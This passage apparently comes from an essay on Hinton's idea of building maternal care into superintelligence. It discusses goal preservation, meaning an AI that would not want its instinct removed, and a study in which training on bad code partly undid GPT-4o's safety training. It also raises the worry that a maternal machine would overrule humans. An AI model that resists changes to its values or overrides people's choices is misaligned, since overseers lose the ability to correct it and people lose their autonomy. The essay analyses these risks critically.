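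If intelligence brought care with it, nobody would need to build care in. Hinton's example of a mother and her baby also suggests that the two are separate. A mother doesn't look after her baby because she is cleverer than it is. Rats look after their young too, and a brilliant neighbour may only want the baby to stop crying. In terms of the earlier example of the agent that wanted proofs, Hinton is asking designers to set a high *w*, the weight the agent gives to human welfare, rather than wait for greater skill to raise it.

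He expects that a caring superintelligence would not want to remove its maternal instinct, because it would not want people to die. Goal preservation would then work in humanity's favour, but only if the designers first gave the machine real care, which nobody yet knows how to do. If Heylighen is right, animals' drives come from bodies that had to survive and reproduce, so designers would need a substitute for that history. Training on 6,000 pieces of bad code partly undid the training that made GPT-4o harmless, so the substitute would also have to be much harder to undo.

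A mother's care has limits as a model for a superintelligence. Mothers usually care most about their own children, so designers would have to make sure that the machine regarded all of humanity as its own. Mothers also overrule their children, and most children put up with this knowing that they will grow up and decide for themselves. People living under a maternal superintelligence might never get to make their own decisions.
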